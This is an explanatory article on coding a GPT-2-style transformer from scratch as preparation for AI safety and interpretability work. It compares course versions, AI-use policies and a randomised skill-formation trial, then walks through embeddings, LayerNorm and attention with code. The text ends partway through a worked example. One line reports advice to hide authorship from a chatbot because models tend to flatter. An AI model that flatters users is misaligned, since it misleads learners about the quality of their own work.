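# Writing a GPT-style transformer from scratch as training for AI safety research

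## What the exercise is and who recommends it

Writing a GPT-style transformer from scratch is a programming exercise for people who want to do technical AI safety research, which studies whether AI systems will behave as their makers intend and how to get them to do so. The learner codes a small language model by hand. A language model is a program that takes in text and scores what might come next. Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that alternates attention layers with MLP layers. Attention layers copy information from earlier places in the text to later ones, and MLP layers process each place separately. Learners usually copy the design of the smallest model in the GPT-2 family, which OpenAI published in 2019.

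The exercise has three parts. First, the learner writes the model's computations in Python. Next, the learner loads OpenAI's trained GPT-2 weights into that code and compares its output with that of a trusted copy. Finally, the learner trains a separate, much smaller model from random weights until it produces something like text. An unofficial study guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch*, splits the work the same way.

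The middle part, loading OpenAI's weights, is the main check on the code. A transformer with a mistake in it will often train anyway, because training adjusts the weights to work around the mistake, and the only symptom may be a somewhat worse result. OpenAI's weights fit one exact computation, so if the code computes anything else, its outputs won't match the original model's.

Writing a transformer "from scratch" still means using a library for matrix multiplication, and versions of the exercise differ in how much other existing code they allow.

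### From a sentence to a prediction

A Stanford textbook chapter, *Transformers*, uses the words "So long and thanks for" as its running example. GPT-2 receives text as a sequence of numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list of 50,257, and replaces each token with its number on the list. Each word in this example is one token, which includes any space before the word. The token " and" is number 290, and " for" is number 329. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens. *Build a transformer*, from arena-in-12-weeks, gives the example of "Mechanistic interpretability", which becomes five tokens ("Mech", "an", "istic", " interpret", "ability").

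The model looks up each of the five numbers in a table and gets back a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The table is part of the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same whatever the input text. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and 38.6 million of them are in this table (50,257 rows of 768). The model's activations are the numbers it computes from the text, so they change when the text does. For this sentence, they start as a grid of 5 by 768, with one row per token.

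Twelve pairs of attention and MLP layers then revise the grid, each adding something to every row. By the end the row for " for" can hold information from the four tokens before it. The model multiplies that row by one more matrix and gets 50,257 logits, a raw score for every token that could come next. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn logits $z$ into probabilities $p$, the code raises $e$ to each logit and divides by the total:

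$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between logits. If " all" has a logit 2 higher than " the", the model gives " all" about 7.4 times the probability ($e^2 \approx 7.4$).

This is next-token prediction, and it is all GPT-2 does. To write a paragraph, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model also makes a prediction at every position, so five tokens give five predictions in one pass. The row for "So" gives scores for what follows "So", and the row for " long" gives scores for what follows "So long". In training, the code compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

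Nearly all of this teaching uses PyTorch, a Python library. PyTorch stores grids of numbers, called tensors, and multiplies them quickly on an ordinary processor or a graphics card. It also records the arithmetic so that it can compute how a small change in any weight would change the model's error, which training requires. PyTorch includes ready-made transformer layers, but learners are not supposed to use them in this exercise.

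### Why GPT-2 small

Later models surpassed GPT-2's writing years ago, but it is the usual target for this exercise because anyone can download its weights and because it is small. At four bytes per weight, its 124 million weights take up about half a gigabyte, so an ordinary laptop can run it. *Transformer Explainer*, an interactive teaching tool, even runs a copy of GPT-2 inside the user's browser.

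Those two reasons would now fit many other small models. GPT-2 small remains the usual choice out of habit in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of safety research that tries to work out from a model's weights and activations how it arrives at its output. Researchers in that field have studied GPT-2 small in detail for years, so a learner who has rebuilt it can go straight to the published findings and check them on the same model. In September 2025, Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, still asked newcomers to be able to code the field's core techniques on a simple model such as GPT-2 small, though he suggested the much newer Qwen3 as a default model family.

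### Where the advice came from

The exercise was part of organised safety training by January 2022, when Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, held the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it.) A second run followed in August 2022, and Redwood has no plans for another. In the first run, 28 participants spent their second week on transformers. According to the schedule in Redwood's advertisement for the second run, they wrote BERT from scratch and loaded its trained weights, then wrote GPT-2 and tried interpretability techniques on it. BERT is an older Google transformer that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The week before, they had written every layer of an image-recognition network and loaded weights from a trained copy, so MLAB was teaching people to check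 their code against existing weights before this became a habit with GPT-2.

Redwood's Buck Shlegeris justified the method by saying that people learn faster when they implement small things than when they read papers or try to replicate whole ones, because they find out sooner whether they are right. Some participants were surprised at how little of the main curriculum dealt with alignment. He answered that one may as well study machine learning systems directly, because alignment research on them takes basically the same skills as understanding them in general, a premise on which most of the case for the exercise depends.

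Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum is a reading list with exercises that leans towards topics relevant to aligning large language models. Its version of the exercise emphasizes writing a model and training it, whereas MLAB's emphasizes writing a known model and loading its weights. *Replicating Decoder-only Transformer by using William Shakespeare Corpus* describes how one learner worked through the curriculum's first topic by writing a GPT-style model and training it on Shakespeare. This took about 20 hours, and the learner came away more fluent in PyTorch, with some utility functions and ways to debug a model. The three-part exercise seems to combine Hilton's version with MLAB's.

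Later in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, now of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and his girlfriend set out to build several transformers in PyTorch, and he recommended the challenge to others. His main reason was that people outside the field find it hard to tell whether they are good enough to apply for a job in it, and this task is close enough to the real work to help them judge. He suggested that people who found it comfortable consider applying, and that others practise first. He added that employers can look at the finished code, and that even a rejection is more useful if they can point to particular weaknesses. The exercise still works well as a self-assessment if learners are honest about how much help they needed. It is probably less useful as evidence for employers now that full solutions to the best-known version are public.

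*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Nanda and Smith, makes the clearest argument for the exercise as preparation for interpretability research. They write that in most machine learning one can often treat the model as a black box and try to raise its score, whereas an interpretability researcher studies the inside of the model and has to know every part of it. The guide sends readers to a template notebook, a partly empty program with tests for each piece, to fill in without copying and pasting. Nanda and Smith think anyone who can do that can claim to "basically fully understand the transformer architecture". The tests show that the learner knows which computation GPT-2 performs, but they don't explain why its 124 million particular numbers make that computation produce English, which is the question interpretability research tries to answer. Nanda and Smith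 also wanted to make the field less frightening, since they think newcomers wildly overestimate the skills needed to start.

### ARENA and the current advice

Most learners now meet the exercise through ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that puts its whole curriculum online for free. In their report on its second run, O'Rourke and McDougall say it was modelled on Hilton's curriculum and MLAB. The chapter on transformers starts with building one from scratch. Participants rated this chapter best, with a median of 9 out of 10 for structure. In the chapters they liked less, they wanted to build more from first principles instead of using libraries that hid the details. These responses support the method, though the organisers had also tested the transformer material on far more people than the later chapters.

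ARENA has kept the exercise in the same place since. Both of its 2026 runs, in January and February and in May and June, began their interpretability week with GPT models, training and sampling. One participant in the second run said of the day spent on GPT-2 that they had "learned months of work in just a few hours". In the survey, the 26 participants' average confidence that they could build a toy one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 out of 10 before the programme to 9.2 after it.

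That rise is weak evidence, because participants rated themselves and ARENA had no comparison group. The starting figure is also odd. On arrival, the same people rated their ability to build a transformer at 6.6 but their PyTorch at only 4.3, though transformers are normally built in PyTorch. Perhaps many of them had already followed a tutorial at home and remembered it as easier than it was.

People who study ARENA's material on their own get similar guidance on what to prioritize. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) counts twelve sets of exercises in the chapter on transformers and interpretability, starting with "Transformers from Scratch". The notes that accompany the code describe everything after the first two sets as optional, but ARENA's website does not.

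In September 2025, Nanda pointed readers to the same ARENA set. By then he had grown sceptical of much that had excited interpretability researchers a few years earlier, including the hope of completely reverse-engineering a model. But he still put coding a simple transformer like GPT-2 first on his list of basics, within a first stage of study that he limits to a month. He recommends it for two modest reasons, that it builds intuitions for interpretability and that it gives practice with PyTorch.

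### What the safety versions add

Little of this is specific to safety. In winter 2026, students in Stanford's CS 224N coded a transformer "(almost) from scratch" and began training it on their laptops (*Self-Attention and Transformers*, 2026). Another Stanford course, CS336 (2026), also has students write the tokenizer and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), which safety versions usually take ready-made. Sebastian Raschka's book on building a language model is, according to its *Book companion hub*, for readers who want to understand these models "beyond API calls", meaning more than sending text to a company's server and reading the reply. A class on a Harvard site, *Machine Learning from Scratch*, has students write attention and a GPT model by hand for much the same reason.

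Safety versions of the exercise differ in what the code leaves visible. Andrej Karpathy's four-hour video *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024) is a good course in training the model efficiently, and much of it is about making each step faster. One speedup is flash attention, a method of computing attention that never stores the full table of which position attends to which. This has no drawback for training, but an interpretability researcher usually wants to look at that table, so safety versions use the slower method and keep it.

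They also keep the attention heads separate. Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, each with its own learned rules for which tokens to attend to and what to copy from them. Ordinary code stores the weights of all 12 in one large matrix because a single multiplication is faster. This convention is covered in a set of exercises on Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. In the exercises, the learner describes a single head using its own four matrices and writes individual weights by hand so that a head carries out a given algorithm.

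Nothing changes in the result. If head $h$ produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers at some position, and $W_O^h$ is that head's own 64-by-768 output matrix, then the layer adds to the row

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^h$$

plus a constant vector, which is exactly what the single large multiplication gives. Written as a sum, though, the formula lets the learner delete one term and see what the model can no longer do. In the fast version the same 12 contributions are present, but the code never computes them one at a time.

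## Choosing a version, the rules and the help to allow

The exercise has at least five well-known versions. ARENA's set (number 1.1 in its curriculum) and Nanda's template notebook give the learner empty functions to fill in and tests to check each one. Hobbhahn's challenge is to build a transformer before looking at anyone else's implementation. Karpathy's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* is a video to code along with. Jay Mody's *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) replaces PyTorch with NumPy, Python's basic library for arithmetic on grids of numbers. In the first assignment of CS336 (spring 2026), students write nearly everything themselves.

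In the table below, the forward pass is the whole computation from tokens to logits. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Version | The learner writes | Comes ready-made | Check on the code | Left unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 1.1, Nanda's template | Each layer of GPT-2, inside given functions | Outline of the program, tokenizer, weights, tests | A test for each piece | How to divide a model into pieces; the tokenizer and optimizer |
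| Hobbhahn's rules | Attention, the transformer block, then a text classifier, BERT or GPT, and its training | PyTorch's small generic layers, datasets | Plausible predictions; lower loss than an untrained model | Whether the code would match an existing model |
| Karpathy's video | GPT-2 and a full training run, following along | Tokenizer, weights, finished code on the screen | Text generated from OpenAI's weights; later, loss and a benchmark | Making the design decisions unaided |
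| Mody's NumPy version | The forward pass, from the simplest operations up | Tokenizer, weight loader, generation loop, printed solution | Same eight-token continuation as OpenAI's code | PyTorch, batches, training |
| CS336, assignment 1 | Tokenizer, model, loss, optimizer, training loop | Datasets, tests, a few PyTorch base classes | A set of tests; loss on new text | Reproducing GPT-2 from its published weights |

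For someone working alone, the check matters more than anything else in the table, because nobody else will read the code. Hobbhahn's check is the weakest. He and his girlfriend looked at whether the trained model's predictions on some test data were plausible, and whether its loss was lower than a network with random weights would get. A transformer with a bug can pass both tests. Anyone who builds a GPT under his rules can get a stronger check by giving it GPT-2's design and loading OpenAI's weights at the end.

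In Mody's version, the learner deletes the file that contains the model and rewrites it. The finished file has about 60 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. Given the prompt "Alan Turing theorized that computers would one day become", it should output "the most powerful machines on the planet.", as OpenAI's own code does. The program always picks the highest-scoring token, so this test only shows that the right token came first eight times in a row. A model with slightly wrong logits would usually pass. The post also gives the answers as it goes along, but at least one contains an error. In an archived copy, the line that builds the causal mask (which stops a position from using later tokens) has a misplaced bracket that causes a Python syntax error.

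CS336 students start with an empty folder and connect their own functions to the course's tests through a file of adapters, which must contain no real logic. The main thing they write that other learners don't is the tokenizer. It starts from the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The assignment's example text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "widest" three times and "newest" six times. The pairs "es" and "st" both occur nine times, and the assignment breaks ties in favour of the pair that comes later in alphabetical order, so "s" and "t" merge first. After six merges, the tokenizer splits "newest" into "ne" and "west". GPT-2's list of 50,257 tokens came from the same procedure, with 50,000 merges. A learner who uses a ready-made tokenizer loses little for interpretability, as long as they know that it splits words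 by how often letters occur together, not by meaning.

Karpathy builds the model, loads OpenAI's weights and generates the first text in about half an hour of his four-hour course. He assumes some knowledge from his earlier videos, so the course probably works better as a second pass, after learners have made their own attempt to compare with his.

For interpretability, the notebooks with tests are the best default. A failing test shows which piece to look at, which saves a beginner many hours. However, somebody else has already decided what the pieces are. A learner can make up for that with little extra work by writing the model a second time in an empty file. Hobbhahn's version is better for people who mainly want to find out how good they are, because an outline gives away much of what they'd be testing. CS336 suits those who expect to train models for a living.

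### Reported hours

Published time figures range from about 10 hours to about 60, but hardly any two are for the same task. Hobbhahn suggested 5 to 10 hours for attention and the transformer block, 5 for a text classifier, and 5 to 10 each for a small BERT and a small GPT. The total is 20 to 35 hours, or 10 to 20 for someone who builds only the transformer components and the GPT. He and his girlfriend both had experience with PyTorch and machine learning, and he wasn't sure whether his figures were short or long. He thought whether the work felt comfortable was more informative than how long it took.

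When a reader asked Nanda for an estimate, he guessed 10 to 20 hours for writing the transformer, after 10 to 40 hours on the basics of machine learning, but said he was extremely uncertain. He had left such numbers out of his guide because people might feel bad if they expected to finish in under 20 hours and then needed 60.

In *Replicating Decoder-only Transformer by using William Shakespeare Corpus*, a learner who mentions no earlier experience spent about 20 hours on Hilton's exercise and also gathered and cleaned the training text. *Build Your Own GPT-2*, a one-day workshop on ARENA's material, ran from 10 a.m. until dinner at 6:30 p.m., but the organisers also set about 8 hours of preparation and wanted people who were already very comfortable with Python. Participants had a teacher in the room and skipped both the tokenizer and training.

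The longest record is a time log of about 3,550 minutes, or nearly 60 hours. Its author had two or three years of experience in machine learning engineering, almost all of it with images, and had never built a model from scratch in PyTorch. The log includes breaks. Every 40 minutes logged usually meant 30 of work and 10 of walking around, so the working time may be closer to 45 hours. The author spent about 10 to 15 hours understanding the ideas, about 5 preparing data, and much of the rest fixing bugs. The model was also bigger than usual, because the author built the original transformer, which has one stack of layers to read a sentence and another to write its translation, whereas GPT-2 has a single stack.

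All these figures come from people who finished or who teach the subject, and learners who give up don't usually publish a log. Someone who knows Python but not PyTorch might set aside 30 to 40 hours for all three parts, but this is a guess, and taking longer is no sign of failure.

### Library functions, solutions and replacements

The versions differ on whether to allow prebuilt forms of the small parts that lie between plain matrix multiplication and a ready-made transformer. These parts are the linear layer (multiply by a matrix, then add a vector), the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors, and LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to mean 0 and variance 1 and then applies a learned scale and shift. Hobbhahn used PyTorch's implementations of all three from the start, reasoning that they aren't specific to transformers. CS336 bans all three, and from PyTorch's collections of neural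 network parts it allows only a class for storing weights, containers for grouping layers, and an empty template for optimizers. Students can use the rest of PyTorch, and in doubtful cases the staff ask them to consider whether a function compromises the assignment's "from-scratch" ethos.

The small parts take very little code. In *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, the body of the linear layer is one line and that of LayerNorm is four. A learner who is going to load GPT-2 can therefore write by hand whatever can be checked with OpenAI's weights, and borrow the rest. That means writing every step of the forward pass, including these layers. An optimizer can't be checked this way, and a mistake in a handwritten one may only make training a bit slower, so PyTorch's is the better choice the first time.

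As for other people's solutions, Hobbhahn's rule was not to read the source code of any transformer or attention mechanism before writing one. After trying and failing at a particular building block, he could take a peek. The author of the 60-hour log made this into a ladder:

1. Read only the original paper and write code from it.
2. If stuck, read explanations, but skip any code in them.
3. If still stuck after a reasonable time, ask a person about the particular misunderstanding or bug.
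4. Only then look at existing implementations.

The author never reached the last step, but had help from someone who cleared up some misunderstandings and gave advice on finding bugs. Most people who study alone don't have this kind of help.

The ladder also needs a time limit, because it's easy to spend an evening on one misplaced dimension. A good limit is probably an hour on one function without a new idea about what is wrong. The learner can then read the solution to that function alone, close it, and write the function again without looking.

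Hobbhahn let himself replace a part with PyTorch's once he had shown that both gave the same output for the same input. This is a good rule because it makes each replacement a test, but it takes more work than it seems. PyTorch gives every new layer random weights, so the learner has to copy the same weights into both parts before comparing them. Hobbhahn also found that PyTorch transposes and reshapes tensors internally, and that his own code sometimes gave different results even though it was technically correct. People heading for interpretability should still keep their own attention code so they can see which position attends to which.

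### Help from AI

A language model can now write most of this code. CS336's staff say that AI can solve many parts of their assignments "fully autonomously", which makes it harder for students to engage deeply with the material and learn from it. Under their 2026 policy, students may ask an AI model high-level conceptual questions or look up details such as which arguments a function takes, but they may not use AI to write any part of an assignment. The ban covers coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, as well as AI autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as the student types. Earlier students had told the staff that it was easier to engage with the work after turning AI autocomplete off. Ordinary completion of function names is allowed. The staff also provide a file of instructions for the AI and ask students to give it to any agent or chatbot they use.

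Nanda's advice sounds like the opposite. In September 2025 he told newcomers to use language models throughout their studies, and in an interview he said that anyone entering a field without them is making a mistake. He suggests that learners explain a concept to the model in their own words and ask for criticism, pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation because models tend to flatter. He also suggests asking the model for exercises. One researcher he had mentored recommended asking for a Python file of empty functions with good tests, as an easier introduction to coding a transformer than ARENA's exercises.

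However, Nanda agrees with Stanford about the code itself. For exercises like ARENA's, he tells learners to use AI only through a chatbot in the browser, only as a tutor, and never to paste its code. He recommends Cursor, an editor with AI built in, for research but not for learning. He goes further than CS336 in letting the model set the exercises and mark the answers. A model that writes both an exercise and its tests can make the same mistake in both, and a beginner is unlikely to notice. GPT-2 is a good subject for such exercises because the learner can always check their work against OpenAI's weights, which don't depend on the tutor.

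### What a randomised trial found

Some experimental evidence supports writing the code oneself. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a Python library, new to all of them, for running several operations at once. Everyone had the instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone had 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as possible. Afterwards they all took a 27-point quiz without AI, with 14 questions on debugging, reading code and concepts.

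The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred trials). The paper reports this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%. The AI group wasn't clearly faster (p = 0.39), and some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people in the AI group completed the second task, while four in the other group ran out of time.

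The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI also ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think they probably learned by resolving those errors on their own. If so, this matters a good deal for the transformer exercise, where much of the time goes into finding bugs.

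Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
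| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, ended by having it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These differences are striking, but the groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them. Those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better or more curious programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which uses the trial to support its own argument about AI and practice, also treats the average gap as causal and the comparison between styles of use as descriptive.

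In the trial, nine participants pasted the assistant's code and nine copied it by hand, and their quiz scores did not differ notably. This comparison is also small, and the participants again chose their own method, but it suggests that a ban on pasting doesn't achieve much if the learner then retypes Karpathy's code from the screen line by line.

The trial is decent evidence that having an assistant at hand can reduce a learner's understanding, but poor evidence of how much it would do so for someone writing GPT-2. In both cases, people who know Python meet unfamiliar ideas and have an assistant that could do the whole job. But the trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. The participants were paid a flat 150 dollars and had little reason to care about Trio, whereas someone who spends weeks on a transformer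 presumably wants to understand it. The participants were also fairly experienced. Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* describes them as "mostly junior", but according to the paper more than half had been coding for seven years or longer, and only four had under four years' experience. Finally, they used a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need even less from the user, to do more harm to learning, but they didn't test any.

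Studies outside programming have found similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. It also cites a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. Empathetic communication is a very different skill from programming, but the arrangement is similar to the one Nanda recommends, in which the learner does the work and the model criticizes it.

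A ban on AI is also hard to keep. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another platform where they could record screens. People who set the rule for themselves have better reasons to follow it, but uninstalling autocomplete still helps.

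A reasonable compromise is to write the whole forward pass with agents and autocomplete off, and to use a chatbot for concepts, for quizzes, and for hints about a bug after writing down a guess at its cause. Learners can easily misjudge how much they've learned while they still have help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people did better with AI than they did later without it. Once the AI was gone, those who had asked it for help solved 3.42 puzzle items per minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask. A learner can check for the same effect by waiting a few days, then writing the attention layer again in an empty file with the AI off.

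## Writing the GPT-2 forward pass

GPT-2's forward pass consists of embeddings, LayerNorm, attention and the MLP. It is easiest to write these parts in the order the data passes through them, testing each with random weights before starting the next.

A batch of 2 texts, each 6 tokens long, is a grid of integers with shape [2, 6]. The code processes both texts at once without mixing them. These sizes are good for testing because GPT-2 small has no dimension of 2 or 6, so an axis in the wrong place is easy to see. Random test weights should be small. A standard deviation of 0.02 works, and is the default for initializing the weight matrices in Hugging Face's widely used GPT-2 implementation.

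### Token and position embeddings

The first step turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. If token $t_i$ stands at position $i$, its vector is

$$x_i = W_E[t_i] + W_{pos}[i]$$

where $W_E$ is a table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens and $W_{pos}$ is a table with one row for each of 1,024 positions. Both are lookups, with no multiplication.

```python
import math, torch
from einops import einsum

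tokens = torch.randint(0, 50257, (2, 6))     # [2, 6]
x = W_E[tokens] + W_pos[:tokens.shape[1]]    # [2, 6, 768]
```

The model needs the second table because attention compares the contents of vectors regardless of how far apart they are. Without it, the output of a single attention layer wouldn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens. The original 2017 transformer encoded position with fixed sine and cosine waves, whereas GPT-2 learns its position table in training, like its other weights. The table has only 1,024 rows, so GPT-2 can't process a longer sequence.

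One way to check this step is to fill the whole [2, 6] grid with the same token. The two texts should give identical results, but the six rows within each text should all differ. If the rows are the same, the position table isn't being added.

The resulting grid is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output.

### LayerNorm

For the vector $x$ at one position, LayerNorm computes

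$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that vector's 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, which prevents division by zero. Input and output both have shape [2, 6, 768].

```python
def layer_norm(x, g, b, eps=1e-5):
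    mean = x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)                     # [2, 6, 1]
    var = x.var(-1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False)       # [2, 6, 1]
    return g * (x - mean) / torch.sqrt(var + eps) + b   # [2, 6, 768]
```

Setting `unbiased=False` makes PyTorch compute the variance as LayerNorm defines it, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of entries. By default, PyTorch divides by one less than that number, as statisticians do when estimating variance from a sample. With 768 entries, leaving the default in place changes the result by only 0.065%, so the mistake is easy to miss.

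Using PyTorch's default variance in layer norm causes an error that is obvious on a short vector. In an example from *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the vector (2, 2, 3) should become about (-0.707, -0.707, 1.414). With PyTorch's default variance, it becomes about (-0.577, -0.577, 1.155).

### Attention

Attention is the only part of GPT-2 that moves information between positions, and it is the hardest to get right. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head has four matrices of its own. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have shape [768, 64], and $W_O$ has shape [64, 768]. A head does the following:

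1. It multiplies the vector at each position by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ and adds a bias each time. This gives every position a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers.
2. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, it takes the dot product of query $i$ and key $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. This is the score.
3. It replaces the score with minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. This is the causal mask.
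4. It turns each row of scores into weights with softmax, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities.
5. For each position it adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.
6. It multiplies the result by $W_O$ to get back to 768 numbers.

The queries and keys determine where the head copies from, and the values and $W_O$ determine what it copies. In symbols, for one head,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

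The sums run only up to $i$ because the mask makes the later terms zero. The layer's output at position $i$ is the sum of $z_i W_O$ over the 12 heads, plus one bias vector.

PyTorch can compute all 12 heads together if the code stacks their matrices along an extra axis, so that $W_Q$ has shape [12, 768, 64]. `einsum` multiplies tensors along axes that the programmer names, so the programmer rarely has to guess about transposes. CS336 strongly recommends it for this reason.

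```python
def attention(x, W_Q, b_Q, W_K, b_K, W_V, b_V, W_O, b_O):
    q = einsum(x, W_Q, "b i m, h m d -> b i h d") + b_Q   # [2, 6, 12, 64]
    k = einsum(x, W_K, "b j m, h m d -> b j h d") + b_K   # [2, 6, 12, 64]
    v = einsum(x, W_V, "b j m, h m d -> b j h d") + b_V   # [2, 6, 12, 64]

    s = einsum(q, k, "b i h d, b j h d -> b h i j") / math.sqrt(64)
    n = x.shape[1]
    later = torch.triu(torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool), diagonal=1)
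    s = s.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))               # [2, 12, 6, 6]
    a = s.softmax(dim=-1)                                 # [2, 12, 6, 6]

    z = einsum(a, v, "b h i j, b j h d -> b i h d")       # [2, 6, 12, 64]
    return einsum(z, W_O, "b i h d, h d m -> b i m") + b_O  # [2, 6, 768]
```

Dividing by 8 keeps the scores in a useful range. If the 64 numbers in each query and key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have a standard deviation of 8. Two scores that differ by 8 give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, so the head would copy almost entirely from one position. After dividing by 8, the scores differ by 1 and the ratio is about 2.7 to 1.

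In this code, `later` is true at positions the head must not copy from. CS336 uses the opposite convention, in which true means that a position does attend, and describes it as slightly confusing. Anyone combining code from two tutorials should check which convention each one uses.

*GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* masks with minus ten billion because minus infinity can cause NaNs ("not a number" results). It would in that post's code, which builds the mask by multiplying a grid of zeros and ones by the large negative number, and zero times infinity is NaN. The code above writes minus infinity directly into the masked scores, so NaNs appear only if the mask covers a whole row. A correct causal mask never does, because it lets each position attend to itself. With this kind of code, minus infinity is the better choice for a learner because it makes a masking bug easier to notice. If the mask is off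 by one and also covers the diagonal, the first row turns into NaNs. With minus ten billion, the first token would spread its attention evenly over all six tokens, including the five it shouldn't use, without an obvious error.

Learners who write softmax themselves should subtract the largest entry from all of them before taking exponentials. This doesn't change the result, and it avoids computing numbers like $e^{100}$, which is too big for a 32-bit float. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* also gives a sample output for softmax, but correct code won't match it. For the scores 2 and 100, the post prints 0.00034 and 0.99966, which are the right answers for 2 and 10.

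#### A slow version to test against

The fast code is hard to check by reading. It helps to write attention for one head and one text as a plain loop as well, where `q`, `k` and `v` have shape [6, 64]:

```python
z = torch.zeros(6, 64)
for i in range(6):
    s = torch.stack([q[i] @ k[j] / math.sqrt(64) for j in range(i + 1)])
    a = s.softmax(dim=0)
    z[i] = sum(a[j] * v[j] for j in range(i + 1))
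```

This version needs no mask because the inner loops never reach a later token. The idea comes from Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, by a member of Anthropic's interpretability team who often finds attention easiest to think about one position at a time. The post's Rust loop leaves out the division by the square root and doesn't list this among its simplifications. The omission is fairly harmless in a model trained from scratch, because training can make the queries smaller instead, but it gives wrong answers with GPT-2's published weights.

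The loop and the fast version should agree to about five decimal places for every head.

### One head by hand

Three tokens and vectors of two numbers are enough to follow every step on paper. Suppose a head has already computed these:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |

The dot products of token 2's query with the three keys are 2, 0 and 2. Each vector has two numbers, so the head divides by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ instead of 8 and gets 1.414, 0 and 1.414.

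Without a mask, the exponentials of these scores are 4.113, 1 and 4.113, which add up to 9.227. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446. The weighted sum of the values is

$$0.446\,(1, 0) + 0.108\,(0, 1) + 0.446\,(4, 4) \approx (2.23,\ 1.89)$$

Most of that comes from token 3, which token 2 isn't supposed to use. With the mask, the third score is minus infinity, so its exponential is 0. The sum of the exponentials falls to 5.113, the weights become 0.804, 0.196 and 0, and the result is (0.80, 0.20).

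The same steps for all three tokens give:

| Token | Scaled scores | Weights, no mask | Result, no mask | Weights, mask | Result, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707, 0.707, 1.414 | 0.248, 0.248, 0.503 | (2.26, 2.26) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1.414, 0, 1.414 | 0.446, 0.108, 0.446 | (2.23, 1.89) | 0.804, 0.196, 0 | (0.80, 0.20) |
| 3 | 0, 1.414, 1.414 | 0.108, 0.446, 0.446 | (1.89, 2.23) | 0.108, 0.446, 0.446 | (1.89, 2.23) |

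With the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. The last token gets the same result with or without the mask, because no tokens come after it. A test of a single attention layer that checks only the last position therefore can't detect a missing mask.

The output projection comes last. If

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

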